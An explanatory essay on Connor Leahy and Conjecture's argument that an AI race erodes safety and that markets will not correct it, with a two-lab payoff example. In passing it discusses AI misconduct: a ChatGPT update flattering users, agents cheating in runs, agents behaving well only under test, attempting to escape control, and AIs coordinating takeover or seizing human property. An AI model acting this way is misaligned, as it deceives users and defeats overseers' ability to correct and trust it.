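# Connor Leahy and Conjecture's argument that competitive pressure erodes AI safety

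## Who are Connor Leahy and Conjecture, and what do they claim?

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur who became known for building open copies of OpenAI's language models and now campaigns against the race to build stronger ones. He and his colleagues at Conjecture, a London start-up, and ControlAI, a campaign group, argue that companies racing to build smarter-than-human AI cannot keep it safe, because any company that slows down for safety falls behind those that don't. They don't expect customers or investors to correct this, so they want governments to stop the race by law.

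In this argument, an AI race is competition among companies or states to build the most capable AI first. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do any task a human can do on a computer. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans. Leahy thinks it makes no difference who builds superintelligence first. He called it "an adversary" in an August 2026 interview, according to Ashby's (2026) summary in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*. He thinks it would not be a weapon or a tool, and that it would destroy whichever nation built it.

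### From EleutherAI to ControlAI

Leahy's public career began in 2019, while he was an undergraduate. OpenAI had announced a language model called GPT-2 but was holding back the full version, and in June Leahy claimed to have made his own, though it fell short of OpenAI's. In June 2023, two anonymous critics compared the models in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a post on a forum where many AI safety researchers write. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Leahy's model scored 43.79, while OpenAI's full model scored 18.34 and its smallest version 29.41. Leahy had publicly admitted two mistakes. He had let test data mix with training data, and he had taken his samples from a half-trained model. He had also planned to publish the full model immediately, but OpenAI and others talked him out of it, and he released it in November 2019,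 a week after OpenAI released its own.

In July 2020 Leahy founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao, a group of volunteers on a Discord chat server who wanted an open version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They reasoned that some safety research needs a large trained model, and few people outside the big companies had one. They published a training dataset, the Pile, in December 2020, and then the models GPT-Neo in March 2021, GPT-J, with six billion parameters, that June, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, in February 2022. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size.) The largest GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about nine times as many as GPT-NeoX, but the volunteers believed GPT-NeoX was the largest model of its kind open to the public.

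Leahy next founded a company, Conjecture, with Black and Gabriel Alfour, who had run a firm that develops software for the Tezos cryptocurrency. By its own account, Conjecture formed in March 2022 with five early employees in addition to the founders. Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, according to the EA Forum, and the money came from technology investors, including Nat Friedman, Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, and Sam Bankman-Fried. Sources differ on the amount, with the 2023 critics putting it at roughly $10 million in 2022 and Longterm Wiki giving a total of $25 million by that December.

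Conjecture set out to do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. According to the Alignment Forum, its first agenda included interpretability, which tries to work out what computations happen inside a network, and new ways of reasoning about language models. The company changed course in February 2023, when Leahy and Alfour proposed "cognitive emulation". A notice preserved by Longterm Wiki says the aim was to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". A fully aligned AGI would need to have the right goals, since nobody could count on restraining it, while a boundable system would need only limits that its makers know in advance. They planned to get those limits by having the system reason in roughly human steps, unlike an ordinary model, which may reach a good answer in a way no person would choose or could follow.

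The founders thought this was far simpler than full alignment and a useful step towards it. The critics thought it was extremely hard, and complained that outsiders couldn't judge it because Conjecture kept the details secret under its policy on dangerous information. Many of the company's interpretability researchers left after the change.

On 20 March 2026, Conjecture's homepage still advertised a new AI architecture and invited visitors to request a demonstration, according to Longterm Wiki's copy. That same month, Leahy announced in a retrospective that the project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI as its US Director.

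Leahy leads the American arm of ControlAI, a nonprofit that also has a British arm. The American arm lobbies Congress for ControlAI's central demand, a global prohibition on developing superintelligence. Before 2026 he was an adviser to ControlAI. Some accounts call him a co-founder, but the organisation's own pages don't support that. ControlAI's *About Us* gives only Andrea Miotti the title "Founder & CEO", and the biography in its *Connor Leahy* credits him with founding only EleutherAI and Conjecture.

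### The Compendium

The fullest statement of the argument is *The Compendium*, a long document that Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi put online in 2024. Scammell and Conjecture's three founders had written the company's retrospective on its first eight months. Shimi had run an incubator for new researchers at Conjecture and later went to work for ControlAI. Conjecture, ControlAI and *The Compendium* therefore come from one small circle, so finding the same claim in all three is not independent support for it.

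They wrote for people with no technical background. When they published, they said that most of the points had appeared before, but that nobody had put the whole worldview in one place.

In their published summary, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues start with how AI improves. They argue that progress comes from brute force, so it is limited by resources rather than ideas. A few well-funded people who believe in AGI as a cause are driving a corporate race to build it, backed by Big Tech, with governments soon to follow. No formal theory of intelligence shows where progress might stop, so the only evidence is the record, in which machines pass human benchmarks faster and faster. Once AI can do everything a person can do on a computer, it can also do AI research, and the group expects it to advance quickly from there to superintelligence. Humans would then be powerless to control it, and could go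 extinct through its indifference, much as other species have through ours. Preventing this would take Nobel-level breakthroughs and billions or trillions of dollars, and they suspect there isn't enough time. They consider current safety research and regulation inadequate, partly because the racing companies have co-opted much of both. They conclude that humanity must oppose the race and build global institutions mature enough to govern the technology.

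The summary defines AGI twice, first as an intelligence that exceeds that of humans and later as AI able to do all the tasks a human can do on a computer. The argument depends on the second definition. AI research is done on computers, so a system that merely matched people at such work could already speed up the development of its successors, and the authors don't have to assume superhuman ability at the start.

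The argument from the missing theory of intelligence is shakier. Without such a theory, nobody can rule out fast progress, as the authors argue. But nobody can be sure that control needs Nobel-level breakthroughs either. The authors hedge on timing, where they write "suspect", but not on how hard the problem is. One of the first commenters under the announcement raised a similar objection, asking whether training a model away from bad behaviour doesn't in practice carry over to new situations.

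Another commenter pointed out a clear error in the chapter on the state of AI, which compared a large computing cluster's electricity use to that of 1,000 American households. For a cluster of 100,000 top-end chips, the right figure is nearer 121,000. The authors had asked for corrections, and their argument doesn't depend on this figure.

### The charge that they fed the race

Connor Leahy says that AI companies are racing towards disaster, but he spent two years giving away language models with EleutherAI and then took venture capital to start an AI company, Conjecture. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* has the fullest version of the complaint that this record conflicts with his warnings. One of its two authors was a technical safety researcher. It also attacks the quality of Conjecture's research and Leahy's character, but the criticisms relevant to the race are those of EleutherAI's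 models and Conjecture's funding.

Their case about EleutherAI rests largely on its links to Stability AI. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, was active on EleutherAI's chat server and recruited much of his first team there. The company later raised $100 million, branded itself an AGI lab and released most of its work openly, including the image generator Stable Diffusion. It credited EleutherAI's support for the first version of Stable Diffusion. Mostaque described EleutherAI as having "basically split into two", with the people working on capabilities at Stability AI and the alignment people at Conjecture. Another firm, CoreWeave, gave EleutherAI computing power and then used its models to sell a commercial service. Several safety researchers, including Dan Hendrycks, had warned Leahy in private that an open-source collective would be hard to control.

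EleutherAI's work probably sped up AI development less than the story suggests. GPT-NeoX came out a year and a half after the group set out to match GPT-3 and was still a fraction of GPT-3's size, so EleutherAI widened access to a technology that others had already taken further. Safety researchers also used its models, including GPT-J in a well-known study of how a network stores facts. The critics acknowledged this use, and that by 2023 Stability AI had not done much to advance the underlying algorithms. But they judged that EleutherAI had mostly failed at its safety goals and had helped create one more competitor.

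The critics worried mostly about what Conjecture would do in the future. Venture investors held about a third of the company, and many of its backers, as far as the critics knew, had little interest in alignment. The critics estimated that a third of the staff already worked on products. The first product was Verbalize, a transcription tool they thought no more powerful than free alternatives. They argued that if a Conjecture product took off, competitors would copy it, perhaps using a stronger model from OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to rent a model of that class from a rival or join the race by training its own. One commenter objected that the critics had never asked the investors what they wanted. Another replied that it is sensible to assume venture capitalists want profit.

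Leahy's changes of mind were another concern. In 2019 he wanted to release his copy of GPT-2, then held it back. By 2021 he was arguing that releasing large models helped alignment. In 2022 he published a secrecy policy for Conjecture that was among the strictest at any AI company, and stricter than the critics would have advised. They doubted it would last because Leahy, or a majority of the owners, could cancel it at will. That objection is fair, and it applies to any promise a company makes only to itself.

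Conjecture's leaders called the post a hit piece and declined to answer it line by line. They said that releasing small open models in those years had been a question of costs and benefits, and that the critics themselves had called Leahy's reasoning plausible. They accused OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic of building superintelligence "because they want to", not because markets or investors demanded it. Leahy had signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development, but none of those companies' leaders had. Conjecture's leaders wrote that anyone who cared about the race should push for a ban on superintelligence, yet the critics were recommending jobs on the alignment teams of the companies building it. The critics answered that other companies' conduct does not negate Conjecture's. They had already rated its contribution to the race far below OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

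Much of this is about Leahy rather than AI. His botched student replication and his reversals on openness are reasons to check claims that rest on his word alone. The post also reports confidential complaints about how he presented Conjecture to funders and officials. These deserve little weight either way, because outsiders can't examine them and Conjecture could hardly answer them. None of this affects whether a company that slows down for safety falls behind one that doesn't, and Leahy could be right that a race is dangerous even if he helped it along.

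Only one part of this history bears on the argument, and it mostly supports it. EleutherAI's founders wanted models for safety research, while their sponsors wanted the capabilities and got them. That is a small, well-documented case of commercial interest prevailing over a safety motive. Conjecture is a less clear case. The critics thought it likely that the company's products would eventually stall and that it would turn to scaling up language models. It never became a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models of its time, and in 2026 it wound down. Leahy's side could cite this as an example of the argument, since the cautious firm is gone while companies racing to build more capable models remain. But start-ups often fail, and this one had an unproven product and research that its own leaders called weak.

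The EleutherAI episode undermines the explanation Conjecture gave in its reply. If the big companies race simply because their founders want to, then founders who worry about safety should produce a different result. Leahy was worried about safety when he ran EleutherAI, but the group still supplied people and know-how to a self-described AGI lab. The summary of *The Compendium* gives a somewhat better explanation, that the race is driven by the belief that AI will bring extreme power to whoever builds it first. Anyone who believes this has a reason to hurry as soon as someone else believes it too, whatever their views on safety.

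## How, on their account, does competition wear down safety?

Leahy says the race begins with what he calls the dominance doctrine, the belief that whoever builds a superintelligence can tell it what to do and then rule the world. Many people now believe this, he told the podcaster Nate Hagens in The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025). Leahy thinks the doctrine is false because nobody knows how to make such a system obey, but people who believe it and can raise money are enough for a race.

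Leahy says the push to build AI started with the founders of a few specialist companies, first at DeepMind and then at OpenAI and Anthropic. In his account, they had wanted for years to build AI and use it to create a utopia. Big Tech then followed with money.

Big Tech's motive is more ordinary. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that describes the race similarly, argues that most companies have to pick an industry to sell to, but the owner of a general AI could try to sell to all of them at once. The heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have mostly played down the risk of extinction, while those of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have warned of it. Much of the funding therefore comes from people who see less need for caution than the founders do.

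### Why safety gives way

Leahy contrasts AI with aircraft, which are very safe even though their makers compete. A company that doesn't understand aerodynamics and materials will build a plane that crashes, so it has to learn a good deal about safety just to have a product. AI developers supply examples and computing power instead of writing a model line by line, and a training process adjusts the model's numbers until it does well on the examples. With more data and bigger computers, the model gains new abilities whether or not anyone understands how it works. A company can therefore skip the extra expense of understanding its model without falling behind.

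That is the most important step in the argument, and Leahy states it a little too strongly. Customers don't want a model that ignores instructions or makes things up, so some safety work pays for itself. *The Compendium* answers that companies turn safety research to commercial use. It says that interpretability could help companies race faster. It also criticises scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI whose work people can't check unaided. It describes this as training faults away one at a time, which it says hides problems and helps Anthropic sell chatbots.

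A commenter under the announcement objected that they never explain how interpretability would speed up the race, and that scalable oversight covers too many methods to dismiss as a group. Both objections are fair, since a method can improve a product and also make it safer. Their argument still supports a narrower claim, that competition gives companies a reason to fund the safety work customers notice and much less reason to fund other safety work.

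Leahy also expects competition to affect the companies that buy AI. If AI workers are cheaper and faster than people, a firm that replaces its staff earns more, and its rivals copy it. Boards then appoint an AI as chief executive because it does the job better, and politicians take its advice because it is smarter than their advisers. In this way, people deliberately hand over control, one decision at a time. This account is in tension with another claim he made to Hagens, that the step from AGI to superintelligence might take a year or less. He said himself that on that schedule, superintelligence would arrive long before most firms had automated their jobs.

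Finally, Leahy and colleagues say that the racing companies undermine regulation and stoke conflict between nations to justify going faster. Leahy told Hagens that the companies had changed their story within a year. They used to promise utopia, but a private company with that much power would also have power over the US government, so now they promise to give the government control of the technology. Every other country would then face a superintelligence under foreign control, which gives it a reason to want its own. He noted that Alibaba had already named artificial superintelligence as a goal in its report on the Qwen 3 model.

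The evidence that companies resist regulation because of the race is weaker. *The Compendium* contrasts OpenAI's stated support for regulation with its response to the European Union's AI Act. The same commenter pointed out that a company can want regulation and still object to a particular law, so the charge depends on what the Act required.

### A worked example

Two imaginary labs show how the pressure works. The example is an illustration and the numbers are not Leahy's.

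The labs compete for a prize worth 100, which nobody gets if there is a catastrophe. If both are careful, the risk of catastrophe is 5% and they are equally likely to win. If only one goes fast, the risk rises to 20%, and the fast lab wins 80% of the time when catastrophe is avoided. If both go fast, the risk is 35% and they are again equally likely to win. A lab's average payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times its chance of then winning, times 100. For a fast lab with a careful rival, that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64.

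| A lab's average payoff | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 47.5 | 16 |
| **Lab goes fast** | 64 | 32.5 |

Each lab gains 16.5 more by going fast, whatever its rival does. So both go fast and end up with 32.5 each instead of the 47.5 they could have had, and the risk of catastrophe is seven times higher. A promise between them wouldn't hold, since each would gain by breaking it. Both would be better off under a rule that someone else enforced.

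Some people in the industry now describe their position in much the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found AI executives and researchers who increasingly thought they couldn't safely slow the race alone and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes.

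In the example so far, a catastrophe is no worse than missing the prize. Suppose each lab also counts a loss, L, if the catastrophe happens. Going fast raises the risk by 15 percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 0.15 × L, while the gain from going fast is still 16.5. Being careful becomes the better choice once L exceeds 110.

That condition is easy to meet, because a lab only has to think that the catastrophe would be slightly worse than winning would be good. Anyone who expected to die in the catastrophe should readily think so, and then the race would stop.

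### Why leaders who would die too might still race

Competition hasn't stopped, although people inside the labs take extinction seriously. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and says the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

One possible explanation is that leaders doubt their haste adds much danger. If a leader in the example thinks going fast adds three percentage points of risk instead of fifteen, L has to exceed 870 for being careful to be the better choice. Such a leader can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think that slowing down would barely help.

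Another reason labs compete is that they trust themselves more than their rivals, so attempts to make AI safer have put more companies in the race. Sebastian Mallaby, a historian of DeepMind, told Yascha Mounk that each of the early labs set out to be safer than the one before. DeepMind's scientific founders met at a safety lecture. In 2015, Elon Musk and Sam Altman talked about OpenAI as a more responsible alternative to DeepMind, and the people who left to start Anthropic thought OpenAI wasn't safe enough.

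Distrust changes the calculation more than doubt does. Suppose a leader also counts a rival's victory as a loss, of size R. Going fast makes that victory less likely by 31.5 percentage points, so L now has to exceed 110 + 2.1 × R for going fast to seem wrong. If the leader thinks a rival's victory would be half as bad as the catastrophe, R rises with L, so no value of L is large enough and going fast always seems right.

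Leahy's own explanation is less charitable. He discussed the motives of AGI companies in *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), a Future of Life Institute podcast about *The Compendium*. When Hagens suggested to him in 2025 that the leaders were stuck because others would build AGI anyway, Leahy called this "a fake answer". He thought the main driver was "just status and power". He argued that someone as rich and well connected as Altman could lobby for a slowdown, tell every journalist plainly that the race must stop, or at least avoid making it worse.

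A few minutes earlier, though, Leahy had agreed with Hagens that shareholders would throw out any chief executive who put humanity before profit. The two positions are partly compatible, because a chief executive who can't end the race alone may still be able to campaign against it. But if the board would replace anyone who slowed down, the leader's desire for power matters less than Leahy suggests.

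David Krueger, an AI researcher, described the chief executives differently to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca. He said they were desperate. They were a few years from building something that scared them and wanted someone to defuse the race, but they generally didn't believe that was possible, he said. The appeals for outside restraint in September 2026 fit Krueger's account. Leahy said the leaders could make such appeals if they chose, and that they could also stop building, which they haven't done.

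Leahy and his co-authors therefore have to rely partly on ideology. Incentives alone would explain a race among people who don't much mind a catastrophe, but explaining why people who fear one would race also requires the leaders' beliefs about the risk, their rivals or the size of the prize.

Those beliefs could be mistaken. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing isn't in the racers' own interest, with a focus on powerful states. They think supporters of racing underestimate the danger, since a race makes nuclear conflict more likely and technical safety research less likely to work. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, so the prize may be smaller than it looks. In the two-lab example, halving the prize halves the threshold for care, from 110 to 55.

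Finally, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add an option that the example leaves out, which is for states to cooperate, perhaps supported by carefully designed deterrence. They argue that the usual reason for racing, the fear that a rival who got there first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, is an equally good reason for an agreement that stops anyone from gaining it.

This argument works better for states than for companies. A government has to deal with nuclear instability, while a company can ignore it when deciding when to train its next model. A state may also doubt that its rival would keep an agreement, which brings back the original problem. Still, if the paper is right, some of the racers are making a mistake and could be persuaded to stop, which is more hopeful than a trap that no racer can leave on its own.

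### What the companies have done

Companies rarely say they weakened a safeguard because of a competitor, but Anthropic has come close to naming its rivals' progress as a reason for a release. *The Compendium* accuses it of hypocrisy for launching Claude, a leading model, after writing that it generally didn't publish "this kind of work" for fear of speeding up AI progress. The commenter who defended scalable oversight went back to the full passage, in which Anthropic was talking about publishing research methods. Anthropic then said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

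The commenter was right that the authors had quoted Anthropic unfairly, but the full passage supports their argument better than the part they quoted. Anthropic held back a strong model for safety reasons until other companies caught up. Its reasoning was sensible, because releasing a model speeds up a race less when rivals have similar ones. But if every lab reasons this way, the least cautious lab determines when they all release.

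The other dispute is over voluntary safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which a company publishes the safeguards it will apply at each level of AI capability. *The Compendium* calls such frameworks reactive and says that most dangerous industries have to put safeguards in place before any harm occurs. The commenter replied that Anthropic's policy does this too, because it defines a capability level and the tests for it before any model reaches that level, and requires the safeguards to be ready when one does.

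The commenter is more convincing about timing, but the authors have a stronger case when they complain that the companies can rewrite these rules themselves. The commenter thought such changes made sense if Anthropic was reasonable, because a policy should improve as people learn what works. But the argument about competition is that reasonable people under pressure will find good reasons to loosen a rule. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company changed its policy because of new evidence or because of a competitor.

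The best recent counterexample also comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking, and let them use it to secure their software. A company that cared only about winning would have sold the model to everyone immediately.

The restriction on models of that class lasted about two months. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. It is unclear whether competition shortened the wait. The case shows that a frontier developer can delay a release and add protections while continuing to compete. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, the danger Leahy cares about most, because customers and governments can already see the harm from hacking.

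In other cases, outsiders have inferred the companies' reasons. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a podcast interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that AI companies weren't trying very hard to protect their models because the security measures that might work would slow them down against competitors. This is what one would expect if Leahy is right, but the companies did not give that reason themselves.

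Anthropic's quarrel with the US government is harder to classify. The company refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. In February 2026 the government barred it from federal contracts, and OpenAI soon offered to do the work, according to *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinionated magazine article from Dispatches. Competition didn't wear down Anthropic's policy, since the company kept its limits even after losing access to federal contracts. But a buyer who can turn to a rival has little reason to accept any company's limits.

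## Why do they think markets will not correct the problem?

Competition also lets buyers drop a company whose AI is unreliable, so supporters of market self-correction expect customers, investors, insurers and lawsuits to push companies towards safe AI without special laws. On this view, nobody involved has to care about AI safety or know how a model works. If a bank's AI agent sends money to the wrong accounts, the bank will look for another supplier. Its insurer will charge more to cover the worse agent, so the bank will pay for the risk before anything else goes wrong. People who lost money can sue, and a developer that expects to lose in court will fix any fault that would cost less to fix than to pay damages for.

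Anthropic hopes that rivals will also copy each other's good habits. It calls this a "race to the top", in which developers have to compete to build the safest systems. There is some evidence for it. Anthropic published its voluntary safety framework in September 2023, and by the following May OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own. But a framework is easy to copy, and a company gives up little by having one until it has to delay a product because of it.

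The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a more aggressive version of the argument. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he argues that markets discipline sellers because, when buyers stay away, sellers must learn from it or go out of business. He also thinks caution kills people. The magazine Prospect summarizes his view as being that anyone who slows AI down has the blood of future generations on their hands.

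Delaying AI does harm people if AI can find new medicines. But Andreessen's argument works only if the danger is small, because extinction would also prevent future generations from living. Leahy objects to treating all AI as one thing. In a 2026 episode of the Modern CTO podcast, *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he complained that when he calls superintelligence dangerous, companies ask whether he opposes AlphaFold, a system useful in medicine. He doesn't oppose it, and he thinks many AI applications are nowhere near superintelligence.

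### Costs the seller doesn't pay

Leahy's main economic objection is that the people who cause harm with AI don't bear it themselves. On The Great Simplification, he told Hagens that strangers who seemed to him mentally ill had long emailed him their theories of consciousness and the universe. On the day an update made ChatGPT agree with almost everything its users wrote, he said, he got ten times as many of these emails, with screenshots of ChatGPT telling the senders they were right. He imagined people in Silicon Valley looking at the same conversations and admiring the engagement figures. He called this "a massive cost being put on society."

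Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction and so is missing from the price. Leahy compared it to pollution. He doubted that AI or social networks would still be profitable if companies had to pay for all the harm, and he thought social media companies would "all fall apart". He gave no figures to support these guesses.

Some of the people harmed are customers, which weakens the argument that customers will punish bad products. Leahy gave the example of gambling apps, where he said something like 5% of users bring in nearly all the profit. The companies design the apps to find those users and keep them betting, and an addicted customer doesn't switch to a safer supplier.

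The ChatGPT episode also supports the view that markets can correct such problems. By Leahy's own account, the flattering version lasted only a couple of days, and OpenAI withdrew it after users complained. But customers who noticed the flattery were much less likely to notice a stranger's delusions, and Leahy said those emails were still coming.

He was talking about social media and existing chatbots. Neither he nor Hagens applied the idea of an externality to extinction, but the rest of the argument can be reconstructed from what he and his co-authors believe about the danger. A chief executive whose AI kills everyone dies too, so the harm isn't wholly external, but that is only one of about eight billion deaths. The loss in the two-lab example was only the lab's own, so even a lab that weighed it perfectly would leave out the harm to nearly everyone.

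Investors and insurers don't correct the problem. An investor who expects extinction can bet against AI companies, but the bet pays only if other investors become frightened while the stock market still exists. An insurer has no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to make a claim.

The threat of lawsuits becomes too weak a deterrent even for accidents far short of extinction, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage to society is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $1 billion. It has a financial reason to spend up to $1 billion on removing the risk, although society would gain even if it spent almost $100 billion.

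This argument about damages is also a reconstruction. Leahy himself said that people can still go to an executive's house and serve a lawsuit, but can't do that with an AGI. He meant that society has to act while humans still run the companies.

Lawmakers could narrow the gap by making developers buy insurance, or by letting courts award extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been enormous. Both measures would be much milder than the prohibition Leahy wants, but they would still be special laws, so anyone who proposes them has already accepted that markets will not correct the problem on their own.

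### Learning too late

Companies usually make products safer by finding out what goes wrong. Joel Beasley, the host of Modern CTO, thought governments worked the same way. People died in cars for years before the law required seat belts, and he expected it would take a disaster on the scale of 9/11 to get superintelligence banned.

Leahy thought this was half right. He said a shock helps only if people have already drafted the bills and won over the politicians, and pointed to the decades of organising behind the American civil rights movement. He thought a single AI disaster that would change everyone's mind would either never come or come too late.

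He was talking about politics, but the same reasoning applies to markets. After a plane crash, other passengers can choose another airline and other manufacturers can study the wreck, but extinction would leave nobody to do either.

That matters only if the fatal failure comes before people have learned enough from smaller ones to prevent it. Leahy told Modern CTO that there was already a warning every two months and that "nothing has happened". But as he had just described, the White House had recently taken Anthropic's Fable model offline over a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to do what its makers forbid. He had heard that Fable was due back the day he spoke, so the government's response was brief, but it came before customers acted.

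Technologists protested in an open letter that the decision was unfair, because every model has jailbreaks and nobody knows how to get rid of them. Leahy thought this made the models more dangerous. The signatories had a reasonable point about singling out one product, since its users could move to another with the same weakness. But a shared weakness also makes it harder for the market to correct itself, because customers can't punish a fault by switching products if every product has it.

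Buyers also cannot easily judge the danger Leahy cares about most. They can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes working code, but not whether its developer could control a much stronger successor, and the developer may not know either. Leahy said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently estimated that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what goes on inside their networks.

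In most markets, a seller who knows more than the buyer can offer a guarantee. A used-car dealer with a sound car, for example, can promise to pay for repairs. A guarantee against losing control of a superintelligence would be worthless, because the seller doesn't know whether the system will stay under control and couldn't pay for the damage if it didn't.

Leahy compares AI development to driving in thick fog with a cliff somewhere ahead. He says the driver should stop or go slowly enough not to drive over the edge. Customers can tell a company how much they like its product, but they can't judge how close the danger is any better than the company can.

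### Would AIs trade with people and obey the law?

Leahy has considered the possibility that markets would not protect people once AI has overtaken them, though some critics think they could. He told Modern CTO about the philosopher Nick Land's idea that capital might keep replacing labour until it needs none. Although Leahy finds Land's writing vile and doesn't recommend it, he said the idea makes little sense for factories but a good deal more for AI, which might one day run and reproduce itself without workers.

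In the comments under the announcement of *The Compendium*, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, objected that people who fear an AI coup picture a billion copies of a model acting as one. He thought the copies would struggle, as human plotters do, to organise a coup without being detected. He expects AIs to end up with most of the world's wealth and power, but thinks they are more likely to do so lawfully, by gaining rights and working within existing institutions.

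*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* describes how an AI with legal personhood could take a job, earn property and trade with people, even if its goals were quite different from theirs. Barnett argues that such AIs might well leave humans better off, because trade can benefit both sides.

Another commenter replied that copies of one model would have nearly the same values and so would coordinate far better than any army. The commenter also drew on *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay that argues markets enrich people only because enriching others is the best way to enrich oneself. If human work is worth almost nothing, the commenter argued, making people better off is no longer a good way to get rich, and AIs have at least a weak incentive to take people's land and capital instead.

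The usual economic answer is David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which explains why even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade. Suppose an AI can make 100 parts or do 100 repairs in an hour, while a person can make one part or do ten repairs. The AI gives up one part for each repair it does, while the person gives up only a tenth of a part. If the AI trades half a part for each repair, the person gets five parts for an hour's work instead of making one. The AI gets ten repairs for five parts, instead of giving up ten parts to do the repairs itself.

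Now suppose the person lives on land where the AI could make another 50 parts an hour. The AI would gain five parts an hour by trading with the person and 50 by taking the land. Ricardo's law shows that both sides gain from trade if each keeps what it owns, but it gives no reason why the stronger side should let the weaker one keep anything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* uses the example of Europeans, who took Native Americans' land instead of leaving it to them and growing rich through trade, because the land could be worth more than the trade.

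If the law holds, a landowner does very well, since the AI would pay up to 50 parts an hour to use the land, but a tenant who earns five is in trouble. Trade would therefore protect owners much better than workers, unless governments taxed some of the new wealth and shared it out.

Barnett also expects people to become economically obsolete after AGI, but peacefully, and to live much as retired people do now, on their property and government benefits. So the value of labour can't settle his disagreement with the other commenter. *AGI will not make labor worthless* disputes that people will become obsolete, on the grounds that workers' share of total income has stayed steady for at least 200 years. But throughout that time people were still needed for the work machines couldn't do, and AGI would leave much less of it.

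The argument depends on the premise that AIs would keep respecting human property once people could no longer defend it. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book about superintelligence, argues that AIs would not. They might need property rules among themselves, but they could leave humans out. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen doesn't get a reputation as a thief, and an AI that took human property might not get one among other AIs. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds to check that a promise was honest, which people couldn't do.

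Barnett's best answer is that humans, unlike hens, built the legal system and can talk to the AIs living under it. Traditions do sometimes outlast the power of their founders. His comparison with retirement is weaker. Pensioners keep their savings partly because they can vote and partly because the workers who support them expect to grow old too, whereas no AI expects to become human. AIs that were good enough at lobbying and writing contracts could also take people's property without breaking the law.

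Peter Salib, a law professor, thinks peace between humans and misaligned AIs would take deliberate legal change. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), he treats the two sides as players in a game. They could ignore each other, for example if the AIs left to collect resources on Jupiter, but he argues that under current law each side has reason to attack first. He proposes letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose from a war. Even on this hopeful account, governments have to act before trade can protect anyone, and trade protects people only while they have something the AIs want.

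Another commenter raised what seems the most serious objection to Barnett, which is that assuming AIs will obey the law even when breaking it would serve them better means assuming that someone has nearly solved alignment. Barnett could still be right about what happens, but then the AIs' values would be keeping people safe, not the market.

### Faults that buyers can see

For now, AI agents work for people, and buyers can compare them. Suppose an independent tester gave every company's agent the same tasks and published how often each one cheated, with rates ranging from 1% of runs for the best agent to 50% for the worst.

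A gap that wide would count against the view that competition lowers every company to the same level. If the agent that cheated least were also among the most capable on sale, it would show that a developer can reduce cheating and still be a leader in the field.

But the gap alone wouldn't show that customers had caused it. If the agents that cheated most improved quickly in their next versions or lost customers, that would be better evidence that the market was correcting itself.

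Cheating is also an easy fault to find. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs, a thousand test runs would turn up about ten cases. But if it tries to escape its developer's control once in every 100,000 runs, ten thousand tests would miss this about nine times out of ten. If customers then ran the agent a million times a day, it would make about ten attempts daily. The developer can learn from failed attempts and fix the agent, but will not get that chance if the first attempt succeeds and nobody can undo it.

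Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the agent behaves the same way in tests as at work. A capable enough system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Fixing the visible faults could also lead customers to trust agents with more work, so the first serious failure would do more damage.

Supporters of market self-correction could reply that the training that stops an agent from cheating may also make it less likely to resist control, so customers who pay for honest work would also be paying for some safety. This is plausible for today's agents, whose work people can still check, but nobody has shown that it would hold for a system much smarter than the people testing it.

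## What do they propose instead, and what have their campaigns achieved?

If customers won't make AI companies slow down and no company can safely slow down alone, something has to slow all of them at once. Leahy and his colleagues want governments to do this by prohibiting superintelligence everywhere. In the two-lab example, a lab gains 16.5 by going fast, so any expected penalty above 16.5 would make both labs careful.

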